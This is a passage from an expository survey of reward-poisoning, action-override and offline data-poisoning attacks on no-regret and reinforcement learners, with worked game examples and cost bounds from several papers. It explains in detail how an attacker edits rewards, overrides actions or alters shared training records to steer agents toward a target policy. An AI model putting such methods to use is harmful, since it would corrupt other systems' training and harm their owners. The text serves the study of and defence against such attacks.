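The two tables with the minimum cost, 1, are the ones compared earlier. The bottom-right entry stays at 0 in both.

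Rebuilding the whole table for every possible target reward would be slow. Han and colleagues speed up the search by working through the permitted values in order and updating the size of the required change from one value to the next. For a large table and a short list of values, the search takes time roughly proportional to the number of table entries.

Tests of the algorithm used random games with six actions for each player and ten permitted values, all drawn from between −10 and 10, and a randomly chosen target. In every trial, a search for all Nash equilibria of the new game found only the target. The sizes of the changes matched those from integer programming, a slower general method, to within 0.0000001. These tests support the claim that the algorithm finds the table with the smallest change, but they involved no learning agents.

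### Two values when the game need not stay zero-sum

For games with more players, or with rewards that need not add up to zero, Han and colleagues make each player's part of the target a dominant action, as Ma and colleagues do. Two permitted reward values are enough, because the administrator can give a player the higher value when it plays its part and the lower value otherwise. The players no longer compete, because each player's reward depends only on its own action.

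Making the target actions dominant keeps learners on them, but it can require a larger change to the rewards than necessary. A dominant action must do better than the player's other actions against every combination of the opponents' actions, including combinations that hardly ever occur once everyone plays the target. Han and colleagues give an example of a two-by-two game that has a single Nash equilibrium even though not every player has a dominant action. Their algorithm for these games finds the smallest change that makes the target actions dominant, so a smaller change that leaves the target as the only equilibrium may exist.

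### A player who edits its rival's rewards

Han and colleagues do not let their administrator play. A cheating player has an advantage over the administrator because it chooses its own throws and only needs to influence its rival's. It can also leave its own rewards unchanged, so a win is still worth as much to it.

Suppose the tamperer wants to throw paper while the rival throws rock. It changes two of the rival's rewards, both for rounds in which the tamperer throws paper. The rival's reward for rock rises from −1 to 1, and its reward for scissors drops from 1 to 0. The rival's rewards are now:

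| Tamperer's throw | Rival throws rock | Rival throws paper | Rival throws scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 1 (was −1) | 0 | 0 (was 1) |
| **Scissors** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The table cost is 3, and all the rewards are in range. To find the equilibria, one can repeatedly remove any action that is worse than another against everything still in play:

1. For the rival, rock is better than scissors by 1 against every throw, so scissors drops out.
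2. Without scissors to fear, the tamperer does better with paper than with rock. Paper gives it 1 against rock and 0 against paper, while rock gives it 0 and −1. The tamperer's rock drops out.
3. Against the tamperer's remaining throws, paper and scissors, the rival gets 1 either way from rock and 0 or −1 from paper. The rival's paper drops out.
4. The rival has only rock left, and the tamperer's best reply is paper.

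Paper against rock is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is also strict, because either player would lose at least 1 by switching alone. Any in-range change to the rival's rewards that makes this outcome a strict equilibrium must total at least 3. If the reward for rock rose only to 0, the rewards for paper and scissors would both have to drop to −1, for a total change of 4.

The guarantee for zero-sum games does not apply here, since both players now get 1 when the tamperer throws paper against the rival's rock. If the tamperer also leaves its throws to a no-regret learner, the two learners could settle into another pattern. Suppose they play paper against rock in half of the rounds. In the other half, the tamperer throws rock while the rival alternates between paper and scissors. Each player then averages 1/2. Sticking to a single throw would have earned the tamperer at most 1/4 per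 round and the rival at most 1/2, so neither has any regret, although they reach the target only half of the time. This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which the regret guarantee does not rule out.

The tamperer can avoid this problem by throwing paper in every round. Each time the rival throws anything but rock, it then misses out on exactly 1 by the altered rewards. If its regret after 10,000 rounds is 500, it has thrown rock 9,500 times. A tamperer who wants its own agent to keep learning can pay 2 more in table cost and make rock the rival's dominant action. With both players' rewards counted, the options compare as follows:

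| Change | Table cost | Tamperer's reward at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the game zero-sum | 10 | 0 |
| Make paper dominant for the tamperer and rock dominant for the rival | 10 | 1 |
| Make rock dominant for the rival | 5 | 1 |
| Change only the rival's rewards against paper | 3 | 1 |

All of this assumes a rival that believes its rewards, since one who knew the real rules would answer constant paper with scissors.

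### Paying for the same outcome

The tamperer could also try to get the same result honestly, by paying the rival to throw rock. Monderer and Tennenholtz work out what such a deal would cost an outside party in *K-Implementation* (2011, first presented at a conference in 2003). The party can promise extra payments for particular outcomes, and the players have to trust it to pay. It cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. A k-implementation is a set of promises that leads players who never use a dominated action to the target, at a cost of at most k.

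An outside party can bring about some outcomes without paying anything. In one example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. The fast one is worth 6 to a user who has it alone and the slow one is worth 4, but sharing halves the value. The outside party promises to pay user 1 10 if both pick the fast provider, and to pay user 2 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast provider is now the dominant choice for user 1 and the slow one for user 2, so they pick different providers and neither payment is due.

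For a single target outcome z, the lowest price is

k(z) = Σ over players i of (the most that player i could gain by leaving z alone).

The party pays for z every time the players choose it, so it has to make up for these gains. Promises for other outcomes are free as long as those outcomes do not occur. The price is zero exactly when z is already an equilibrium.

With paper against rock, the winner has nothing to gain by switching, but the loser could switch to scissors and get 1 instead of −1. The total change in rewards needed is therefore 0 + 2 = 2 a round. The other outcomes of rock-paper-scissors need the same total change. In a tie, for example, each player could gain 1 by switching to the winning throw.

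Replacing rational players with no-regret learners does not reduce the payments needed for this outcome. If the rival throws rock against paper in nearly every round, it loses about 1 a round before payments, while always throwing scissors would have earned it about 1. Its average regret can vanish only if the payments make up the difference, so they must average at least 2 a round.

This is a bad deal for a tamperer who also plays the game. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a player who announces its action in advance and promises payments that depend on the outcome. To get a single opponent to choose a particular reply, this player must pay exactly what the opponent could gain by switching to its best alternative. A player who commits to paper and pays its opponent to throw rock would win 1 a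 round and pay 2, for a net result of −1. It could average 0 without paying by throwing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

No other payment scheme would be profitable in rock-paper-scissors. The rival can average 0 before payments by playing the three moves equally often, and the tamperer's payments can only add to that. Since the two players' rewards still add up to zero after payments, the tamperer cannot expect more than 0 against a rival who plays well.

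Payments help when some outcomes have a larger total reward than others. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two defectors get 0.2 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. One player can defect and offer the other 0.2 to cooperate, or slightly more to break the tie. The defector then keeps about 0.8, and the other player is no worse off. The payment only moves money between them, and the gain comes from raising their total reward from 0.4 to 1. A zero-sum game has no such gain to share because every outcome has the same total.

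Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, reach a similar conclusion for owners who let their no-regret agents pay each other. They find that in two-player games such payments never leave either owner worse off, so neither can profit from them in a zero-sum game. In auctions, however, bidders can gain at the seller's expense by having their agents pay each other to bid low. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, this can reduce the seller's revenue almost to zero.

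### Steering towards an outcome the players would leave

Zhang and colleagues could let the average payment shrink to zero because their target was already an equilibrium. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) show in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* that this is impossible for some targets. In their game, two players repeatedly decide whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A mediator who knows the conditions wants both players to invest and can send them a public signal about the conditions.

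A player who stays out gets 0, and a lone investor gets a positive amount z. If both players invest, each gets z + y, where y is positive in good conditions and negative in bad ones. Suppose z is 1, y is 0.5 in good conditions and −3 in bad ones, and good and bad conditions are equally likely. If both invest, each player gets either 1.5 or −2, an average of −0.25. A player whose partner always invests therefore does better by staying out.

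Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, neither signals nor payments that vanish on average can bring no-regret players to the target, even if the mediator combines them. The mediator has to keep paying an amount that does not shrink. They derive a payment M per round that is large enough to make investing the better choice in all conditions:

M > −(z + y_B),

where y_B is the value of y in bad conditions. The paper prints this condition without the minus sign, but its own formula for regret requires it. In the example, M has to be more than 2.

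This amount guarantees success, but a smaller one sometimes works. Players who cannot tell good conditions from bad respond to the average, so in the example a constant payment of just over 0.25 each would make investing worthwhile. Either way, the total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Why false rewards escape this budget

A tamperer who pays the rival to throw rock against paper for 10,000 rounds would spend about 20,000 and win only 10,000. A tamperer who edits the reward table instead changes it once, by a total of 3, and keeps the winnings.

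Somebody has to fund a payment, and the rival's owner receives it. With a false reward, the learner registers 1 for a round in which its owner actually gets −1. The learner responds as it would to a payment of 2, but nobody pays it.

The tamperer can also lower rewards, which a payer cannot do. Raising the reward for rock to 1 only makes it as good as scissors. A payer would have to raise it slightly above 1 to break the tie, but the tamperer can stay in range by lowering the reward for scissors instead.

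The rival also loses the protection that kept it from doing worse than 0 when the tamperer could only pay. Throwing evenly would still give it an average actual reward of 0. But against an opponent that always throws paper, the altered rewards average 1/3 for throwing evenly and 1 for always throwing rock. A learner that trusts the altered rewards will therefore always throw rock and lose every round. False rewards work because the learner is wrong about what it is receiving, unlike payments, which work because the players rightly believe the promises.

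If the tamperer cannot edit the table and has to alter the reward signal instead, the figure is again 2 a round. It has to change the rival's reward from −1 to 1 every time paper meets rock, which adds 2 to the played cost each time. A payer would spend the same amount, but the played cost measures how much the tamperer interferes with the signal and is not deducted from its winnings.

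## Is changing rewards more effective than overriding actions?

A tamperer who sits between an agent and its environment can often replace the agent's actions as well as its rewards, and replacing the actions seems more direct. The mafia boss could substitute silence whenever a prisoner chooses to inform, so that both prisoners would be silent in every round. With changed rewards, the simulated prisoners were both silent in only 85 per cent of 10,000 rounds.

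But the prisoners learn nothing from this kind of override. If the boss treats both of them this way, each gets −2 whatever it chooses, so neither choice adds to its regret and it has no reason to stop informing. If both keep choosing at random, the boss has to override an average of one action per round throughout the game. Changing the rewards instead makes informing the worse choice, so the prisoners inform less over time and the boss has to intervene less often. A boss who edits the reward function itself only has to do it once.

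The main argument for changing rewards is that an override corrects one action, while a changed reward affects what the agent chooses next time. This is true of the simple override above, but not of overrides in general.

### When the interference stops

An agent with a frozen policy doesn't respond to rewards, so only an override can affect what it does. When the override ends, the agent goes back to choosing actions from its own policy. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that overriding a trained agent's actions cannot change its policy. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes attacks on trained agents, which leave the policy as it is, from attacks during training, which may do longer-lasting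 harm.

Interfering during training has the advantage that its effects can last, whether the tamperer changes rewards or overrides actions. If the tamperer keeps replacing an agent's paper with scissors, the agent learns that paper loses to rock. If training ends at that point, the false lesson stays in the frozen policy.

Once the interference stops, an agent that keeps learning receives its true rewards again, but it may take a long time to change its behaviour. Suppose the mafia boss keeps the redesigned rewards in place for 10,000 rounds and both prisoners settle on silence. Silence is better than informing by 0.5 a round during this time, so it builds up a total lead of about 5,000. Under the original rewards, informing on a silent partner is better by 1 a round, so informing needs about 5,000 rounds to catch up. A prisoner who stays silent until then has no regret, so the no-regret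 guarantee allows the silence to continue after the tampering ends for about half as long as the tampering lasted.

Some algorithms recover from tampered rewards much faster than others. Suppose a learner has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5, and tries whichever seems worse in 1 per cent of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, a tamperer changes the better action's reward to 0. If the learner averages all the rewards it has ever received from each action, it will have about 100 zeros for the better one. Once the tampering stops, it needs 100 more tries to bring that average up to 0.5, which takes another 10,000 rounds. If each new reward instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward, it needs only seven tries, or about 700 rounds. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and Rangi and colleagues do not test how long the harm lasts.

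Whether the new behavior lasts also depends on the target. If a tamperer gets two hare hunters to hunt stag and then stops, they have no reason to go back, because hunting stag together is a strict equilibrium of the real game. The silent prisoners, however, have a reason to return to informing once the tampering stops.

### Overrides that teach

Liu and Lai describe an attacker who uses overrides to make the target the best choice for every agent. If all agents choose the target, the attacker leaves their actions alone. Otherwise it replaces them at random with either the target actions or actions that are worse for everyone. The more agents chose the target, the more likely the attacker is to use the target actions. With two agents, that probability is 3/4 if one chose the target and 1/2 if neither did.

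The mafia boss can use this method with mutual informing as the worse outcome. The prisoners then receive these rewards on average:

| | Silent | Inform |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −2, −2 | −2.5, −2.5 |
| **Inform** | −2.5, −2.5 | −3, −3 |

A prisoner who informs does worse by 0.5 whatever the other prisoner does, the same margin as in Ma and colleagues' redesigned game, although the boss hasn't changed any rewards. The boss uses one override on average in each round in which somebody chooses to inform, and such rounds become rare as the prisoners learn.

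This method works if, in every situation, some combination of actions would leave every agent worse off than the target. Zero-sum games never meet that condition, since anything worse for one player is better for the other. But the condition is not necessary, and overrides can control some zero-sum games too. Suppose the target in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to throw rock. Whenever only one player throws something else, the tamperer can replace that throw with scissors, which loses to rock. Both players throwing rock then becomes a strict equilibrium, and no-regret learners settle on it.

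A single agent is easier to control because the substitute action has to be worse only for that agent. Luo and colleagues study agents that choose actions from a continuous range, such as steering angles. Their attacker accepts any action within a set distance of the target and replaces every other action with the worst one available. The number of overrides is roughly at most the agent's regret divided by the smallest gap between an acceptable policy and the worst action. An attacker who doesn't know which action is worst can search for it by repeatedly splitting the range in two and concentrating on the half that seems worse. The search requires more overrides, but their total still grows more slowly than the number of steps. The method works only if the target is not already the worst policy.

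### When the target is already the worst outcome

Liu and Lai prove that there are games and targets for which overrides alone cannot be both successful and efficient. Their example has one stage and two agents, who always receive the same reward:

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each agent's reward** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attacker's target is mutual defection. The agents receive at least 0.1 whatever actions the attacker substitutes, so it cannot make cooperation look worse than mutual defection. It can only make mutual defection look better, by sometimes replacing it with mutual cooperation. To raise the average reward for mutual defection from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, it would have to do this in one round out of nine. These overrides happen when both agents already choose to defect, so they never become rare. They also mean the attacker only partly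 achieves its target, because the agents don't actually defect in those rounds.

Changing rewards works in this game because Liu and Lai allow any reward from 0 to 1. The attacker can leave the reward of 0.1 for mutual defection unchanged and give 0 to any agent that cooperates.

Their second theorem concerns reward changes alone, with all rewards kept between 0 and 1. The example this time has two steps, and the two agents' rewards are again equal:

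| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step (state 1)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Second step, in state 2** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Second step, in state 3** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If both agents defect in the first step, the game moves to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. After any other combination, the probabilities are the other way round. The target is for both to defect in every state, which brings each agent an average of

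0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38

per episode, meaning one run through both steps.

Now suppose one agent cooperates in the first step and defects in the second. The attacker can cut its first-step reward to 0, but no further. In the second step the agents are defecting again, as the attacker wants, and the agent that cooperated is probably in state 3, where defecting pays 0.9. If the attacker leaves that reward alone, the agent gets an average of

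0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

An agent therefore earns 0.44 less by following the target than by departing from it, even when the attacker punishes the departure as hard as it can. To close this gap, the attacker has to change the rewards agents receive when they comply, for as long as they keep complying, so its total cost grows in proportion to the length of play.

Liu and Lai calculate that the attacker must change rewards by at least 0.28 per step. They assume that the attacker moves each of the second-step rewards for mutual defection by at most 0.1, to 0.2 and 0.8. This closes 0.16 of the gap and leaves 0.28 for the first step. They treat bigger changes separately because the total for those also grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but bigger changes can require much less than 0.28. The option with the least total change is to lower the reward for mutual defection in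 state 3 from 0.9 to 0.35, which makes both courses of action worth 0.325. Agents who comply reach state 3 only once in ten episodes, so this averages 0.055 per agent per episode, plus a little more to break the tie. The theorem still holds because it requires only that the total change grows in proportion to the length of play. Over 10 million episodes, the attacker would have to change each agent's rewards by a total of about 550,000.

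Overrides alone also fail in this game, since mutual defection is already the worst outcome in state 2.

Liu and Lai also give a condition under which changing rewards is enough on its own. The reward for complying must be large enough that the attacker, staying within the permitted range, can take away more than the most an agent could gain later by departing from the target now. They calculate that maximum gain as the number of steps left times the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the game. In a ten-step game, nine steps remain after the first and the reward for complying can't exceed 1, so the highest and lowest rewards must be less than 1/9 apart. Liu and Lai acknowledge that their conditions may be too strict to hold in practice. A game that doesn't meet them may still be controllable.

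### Using both levers

The attacker can get around these limits by changing both actions and rewards. When an agent chooses an action other than the target action, Liu and Lai's attacker replaces it with the target action and sets the agent's reward to 0. In the two-step game, an agent that tries to cooperate in the first step is made to defect and gets 0 instead of 0.2. The game continues as if the agent had complied, so trying to cooperate doesn't improve its chance of reaching state 3, and its average reward for the episode is 0.18 instead of 0.38.

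An attacker who both overrides actions and changes rewards needs to know only the target policy. It doesn't have to work out how large a penalty to use, because the override removes anything the agent could gain later. It doesn't have to look for a worse outcome either, because a reward of 0 is lower than any positive reward for complying. In Liu and Lai's methods, an attacker who only changes rewards needs to know the game's rewards, and one who only overrides actions also needs to know how the game moves from state to state.

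The table compares the three methods. M is the number of agents, and "regret" is the upper limit on each agent's regret. For overrides, Δ is the smallest amount by which the target beats the substitute outcome. For reward changes, η is the margin the attacker builds in, and r_min is the lowest average reward any agent gets for complying. The cost is the number of overridden actions plus the total change in rewards.

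| | Overrides alone | Reward changes alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit on wrong choices** | 2M² · regret / Δ | M · regret / η | M · regret / r_min |
| **Limit on cost** | 2M³ · regret / Δ | M² · regret / η | 2M · regret / r_min |
| **Limit on cost with ten agents** | 2,000 · regret / Δ | 100 · regret / η | 20 · regret / r_min |

If the regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so do all of these limits. The columns for the single levers apply only to games that meet the conditions above. The limits for overrides also require the target's advantage at each step to be at least as large as its advantages at all later steps combined.

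The number of agents matters most for overrides because each agent's choice changes the probability of the target outcome by only 1/(2M), so each agent loses less by departing from the target as the number of agents grows. One wrong choice can also lead the attacker to replace everybody's actions. When the attacker changes only rewards, one wrong choice can affect everybody's reward, whereas the combined method affects only the agent that chose wrongly.

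The combined method also produces the target outcome from the first episode, since the attacker corrects every wrong choice. The limit on wrong choices applies to the agents' choices before correction. As the agents learn, the attacker has fewer choices to correct.

Liu and Lai also consider an attacker that doesn't know which policy to aim for and sees only how much each outcome is worth to it. This attacker first explores the game by choosing every agent's actions itself and giving every agent a reward of 1, so that the agents have no reason to prefer any action. It then applies the combined method to the best policy it has found. If it explores for K^(2/3) out of K episodes, its losses and costs both grow no faster than K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million episodes, that means exploring for 10,000. This result applies to agents that use V-learning, an algorithm in which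 each agent learns separately.

In simulations of the two-step game with V-learning over 10 million episodes, the cost and the number of wrong choices grew in proportion to the number of episodes when overrides or reward changes were used alone. Both grew more slowly with the combined method. All three methods worked when the target was instead to cooperate in states 1 and 2 and defect only in state 3.

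### One agent, with and without limits on rewards

Rangi and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for a single agent a year earlier. Their example has two states, and at each of two steps the agent either stays in its current state or switches to the other. Switching earns a reward of 1. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, and may interfere only when it switches, since interfering with the target action would mean interfering in nearly every episode.

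An agent that starts in the first state and stays there gets 0.5. The attacker has to make that better than switching first and then staying in the new state:

| What the attacker does when the agent switches | Agent's total reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 |
| Sets the reward to 0 | 0.6 |
| Replaces the switch with staying | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.25 |

With reward changes alone, switching remains better by 0.1. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a general test for single-agent problems of this kind that finds the largest margin a fixed change to the rewards can give the target. It reports a margin of −0.1 for this example. An override alone can at best produce a tie, but combining an override with reward changes makes switching clearly worse.

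If the learner's regret grows roughly like √T over T episodes, so does the total interference the combined attack needs. Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can succeed against every such learner with substantially less interference, because at least one algorithm can withstand interference whose total grows more slowly than √T.

The result changes if rewards can take any value. The attacker could then give a reward of −0.2 for the first switch, leaving the agent with 0.4, less than it gets for staying. Rangi and colleagues show that reward changes alone are always enough in this setting, even for an attacker who doesn't know the game at first. The attacker keeps estimates of the average rewards and makes the reward for each wrong action low enough to cancel the most that the agent could gain from it later. The attacker never has to learn how actions lead from one state to another. The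 total change to the rewards again grows like √T, ignoring logarithms.

With these penalties, the agent might receive a reward of about −9 when average rewards range from 0 to 1 and nine steps remain. Liu and Lai exclude such attacks from their theorem because the altered rewards would be easy to detect.

### Losing every round under in-range rewards

Ma and colleagues' time-varying design may seem to contradict these results. It leads the row player to lose nearly every round of rock-paper-scissors, with all rewards in range and a total cost that grows only like T^(3/4).

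But Liu and Lai's theorem covers only fixed strategies, which always respond in the same way to the same state and actions. It also requires that other patterns of play remain worse for some agent by an amount that doesn't shrink. Ma and colleagues' method meets neither condition, because its changes to the target's rewards and its margin both shrink towards zero.

This works in rock-paper-scissors because the other throws can be made as bad as the target but no worse, so the largest fixed margin is 0 and a very small change is enough to make the target the better choice. Varying the changes over time doesn't help in the two-step game, where the largest fixed margin is −0.44 if the attacker leaves the target rewards unchanged. A change that shrinks to zero would eventually be too small to close that gap, and the agents would again do better by cooperating in the first step.

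*When Can You Poison Rewards?* classifies problems with a margin of exactly 0 as safe from low-budget attacks. Its argument for that case covers only fixed reward changes, so it doesn't rule out low-budget attacks that vary the changes over time.

The combined method has a similar limit. If rock-paper-scissors rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a player who loses every round gets 0 for complying. An attacker who sets the reward for other throws to 0 therefore makes them no worse than complying. Liu and Lai exclude such cases by assuming that every target action has a positive reward.

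The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker that remembers earlier steps. In the two-step game, such an attacker could give an agent 0 in the second step if the agent had cooperated in the first. Cooperating would then bring 0 in total, and the attacker would never have to change the rewards of agents that comply throughout. But V-learning's regret guarantee, for example, assumes that average rewards depend only on the current state and actions, so it would no longer apply. An agent that estimates the value of state 3 from its average reward there may not connect a bad result in the second step with its action in the first.

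### When each lever is stronger

In a one-stage game, changing rewards can influence the agents' choices at least as much as overriding their actions. The tamperer can directly give the agents any rewards that an override would produce, and these rewards are in range because the original game produces them too. But overrides can't reproduce every reward change. In Liu and Lai's first game, the tamperer can give a reward of 0 for cooperation, which no substitution of actions would do.

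Overrides have an advantage in a game with several stages because they also determine which situation comes next. Suppose the agent in Rangi and colleagues' example could also idle, which gives no reward and leaves it in the same state. A tamperer could then replace every switch with idling. Starting in the first state, an agent that tried to switch and then stayed would get 0.25 in total, compared with 0.5 for staying throughout. Starting in the second state, the totals would be 0.6 and 1.2. Overrides alone would therefore teach the agent to stay. Reward changes alone would still fail, because an agent that switched out of the first state for no reward would then get 0.6 for staying in the second, which is more than the 0.5 for staying in the first state throughout.

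Changing rewards is therefore more effective than overriding actions for controlling what agents learn in a one-stage game, or in a longer game if the changed rewards can take any value. In longer games where the changed rewards must stay within the allowed range, either method may work where the other fails, and some targets require both. In any of these games, a tamperer who needs a particular action in the next round has to override the agent's action, because an agent cannot learn from a changed reward until it receives it.

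## Does it work with recorded data and neural networks?

Agents that learn offline, from a fixed record of past games, cannot test actions, so the argument that low regret leads learners to the target does not apply. Instead, an attacker has to edit the record so that the target is the solution of the game the agents infer from it.

Using recorded data also affects how much the attacker has to change rewards. In live play, it rarely has to apply penalties once the agents have learned to avoid them. In a record, each combination of actions appears a fixed number of times, so the attacker has to alter every entry for the combinations it targets, including those the agents will never play again. But it makes these changes only once, however long the agents go on using what they learned.

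The attacker also needs access to the recorded data. An attacker can get it by being the one who provides the data, as *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Anyone can share recorded experience openly, and developers train agents on it to save resources, so a malicious provider can alter part of the data before sharing it.

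### Making the target dominant in every plausible game

In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues assume that each learner sees everybody's recorded actions but only its own rewards. The simplest learners average the rewards recorded for each combination of actions. The attacker looks for the smallest total change to the recorded rewards that makes each player's part of the target dominant by a fixed margin.

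Attacking each learner separately, with methods designed for single agents, can cost more. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the target is for both players to choose A, and A is already dominant:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the record contains 10 rounds in which both players chose A, 10 in which both chose B, and 90 of each mixed combination. A learner that ignored its opponent's actions would calculate an average reward of 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B. To make A look better to two such learners, the attacker would have to change each player's rewards by a total of more than 60. Learners that take the opponent's actions into account already prefer A, so the attacker doesn't need to change the record.

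More careful learners allow for error in averages taken from only a few records. They put a confidence interval around each estimated reward, and its half-width ρ shrinks like one over the square root of the number of records. A pessimistic learner plans with the bottom of the interval and an optimistic one with the top. The attacker doesn't know which kind it faces, so it makes the target dominant in every game that fits the intervals. In a one-stage game, the lowest plausible reward for the target action must exceed the highest plausible reward for any alternative.

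In a game with several stages, the learners are also unsure what the later stages are worth and which situation will come next. The attacker therefore works backwards from the last stage and tracks the lowest and highest plausible total reward for each action.

Suppose a game has two stages, rewards run from −1 to 1, and ρ is 0.2. The attacker can change the record so that target actions average 1 and all others average −1. In the last stage, a target action is worth between 0.8 and 1, and any other action is worth at most −0.8. In the first stage, a player who chooses the target action gets at least 0.8 now and 0.8 later, for a total of 1.6. A player who chooses anything else gets at most −0.8 now and 1 later, for a total of 0.2. The target action is therefore better by at least 1.4.

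For H stages and rewards between −b and b, the same reasoning shows that the attack is possible whenever

required margin ≤ 2b − (H + 1)·ρ.

Two of the H + 1 half-widths come from comparing two uncertain rewards in the current stage, and each later stage adds one more. The learners' uncertainty about the next situation doesn't matter, because the edited record makes every situation equally good for players who comply.

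Editing recorded data also avoids the problem in Liu and Lai's two-step game, where the attacker had to keep altering the rewards of agents that complied. Here the attacker can alter those rewards too, but only has to do it once.

The condition also shows how many records the attacker needs. Wu and colleagues give a standard formula for ρ. With a 5 per cent chance of error and a margin of 0.01, one-stage rock-paper-scissors needs 21 records of each of the nine combinations. A ten-stage game with one situation in each stage needs 917 records per combination at each stage. More data helps the attacker because the learners become more certain of what they have read, but it also means the attacker has more entries to change.

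The recorded data must include every combination of actions at least once in every situation and stage. If a combination is missing, the attacker has no reward to edit, and some learners may assign that combination a value that makes the target no longer dominant.

In the worst case, the total change needed in the recorded rewards also rises exponentially with the number of players. For a one-stage game with three actions per player and 100 records of every combination of actions, Wu and colleagues' lower bound puts the worst-case total at no less than 1,200 with two players and 81,000 with five. But the number of records also rises from 900 to 24,300, and each contains a reward for every player. The minimum change per recorded reward is about two thirds in both cases, so the total rises steeply because there is more data to change.

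### How many records have to change?

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* shows that the recorded data doesn't have to cover every combination of actions in two-player zero-sum games. Only the entries in the target's row and column of the table matter, as they did for Han and colleagues' administrator, so the attacker needs records of only those combinations.

The paper compares two sets of games. The first contains every game in which the target is the only equilibrium, and the second contains every game that the learners might infer from the edited record. The attack succeeds if the second set lies inside the first. Both sets have flat sides, so the attacker can find the smallest successful edit with a linear programme, a standard method for minimising a total when all the constraints are linear inequalities. To keep the problem linear, the paper replaces the second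 set with a slightly larger box, so the edit may be a little larger than necessary.

The smallest example in the paper is a record of five rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The attacker's target is rock against rock, with a margin of 0.01, and the learners assume each recorded reward is accurate.

| Row player's throw | Column player's throw | Row player's reward before | Row player's reward after |
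|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Rock | Paper | −1 | 0.01 |
| Rock | Scissors | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | Rock | 1 | −0.01 |
| Scissors | Rock | −1 | −1 |

The edit changes two of the five records by 1.01 each, for a total of 2.02. This changes both players' best reply to rock from paper to rock. Wu and colleagues' 2022 attack would not work here because the four combinations that don't involve rock are missing from the data.

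Rock-paper-scissors never gives a reward of 0.01, but an attacker with more records can avoid such values. Suppose each of the five combinations appears 100 times. The attacker can turn 51 of the 100 losses for rock against paper into wins, which raises the average reward from −1 to 0.02, and 51 of the wins for paper against rock into losses. This changes the reward by 2 in 102 of the 500 records, and every reward is still one for a win, a loss or a tie. Anyone who knows the rules could still see that some of the results are wrong.

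Caution makes the learners harder to fool. With Wu and colleagues' formula and a 5 per cent chance of error, 100 records per combination give each interval a half-width of about 0.46. The average for rock against paper then has to exceed the average for rock against rock by about 0.92, so the attacker has to reverse 97 of the 100 results for each of the two combinations. With fewer than 85 records per combination, the intervals are too wide for the attack to work. This minimum is higher than the 21 records needed to make the target dominant, because in a zero-sum game the target's reward has to fit between the rewards in its row and those in its column. If the players' rewards can change independently, both can get the highest reward at the target.

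Longer games need much more data. The paper shows that an attack always exists if the half-width is at most (b − margin)/(4H). Meeting this condition in the ten-stage game above would take about 49,000 records of each relevant combination, although the attack may work with fewer.

The paper also tests the method on matching pennies, with each win worth a random amount between 0 and 1 and each loss between −1 and 0. The target is for both players to choose heads. The table compares the average total change with a simple attack, which sets rewards to fixed values, and with the 2022 attack.

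| Records per combination | Linear programme | Simple attack | Making heads dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 16.08 | 18.31 |
| 100 | 99.47 | 250.46 | 198.38 |

The costs in the last column are about twice those of the linear programme, but they probably overstate the change in rewards needed for dominance. On average, raising the first player's reward for heads against tails by just over 1 would make heads dominant for both players, as long as the game stays zero-sum. The 2022 attack treats the players' rewards as separate numbers, so its cost includes changes to both.

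Neither method can make learners adopt a mixed strategy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. A tiny change to one reward changes the equilibrium mixture, so no single mixture can be the only equilibrium in every game that uncertain learners consider plausible.

### When estimates share features

These two methods keep separate records for every combination of actions in every situation. Large games have far too many situations for that. A neural network instead estimates rewards from features that many situations share, so changing the reward in one situation also affects the network's estimates for others.

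A linear decision problem is a simpler model with the same property. It describes each action in each situation with a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The probabilities of moving to each next situation also depend linearly on the features. An ordinary table is a special case in which every entry has its own feature.

Shared features can make a target impossible to reach with little change to the rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between slow, medium and fast speeds and estimates the reward as a straight-line function of speed. A straight line is either flat or highest at one end, so no weights can make the medium speed better than both of the others. If the agent also uses the square of the speed as a feature, it becomes more flexible but also easier to control, because its estimate can now peak in the middle and the attacker can aim for the medium speed.

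*When Can You Poison Rewards?* turns this idea into an exact condition for single agents. The attacker looks for new reward weights that meet three requirements:

1. In every situation that the target policy reaches, the target action leads to a higher total reward than any other action, by a margin of at least ε.
2. The rewards for following the target policy stay the same.
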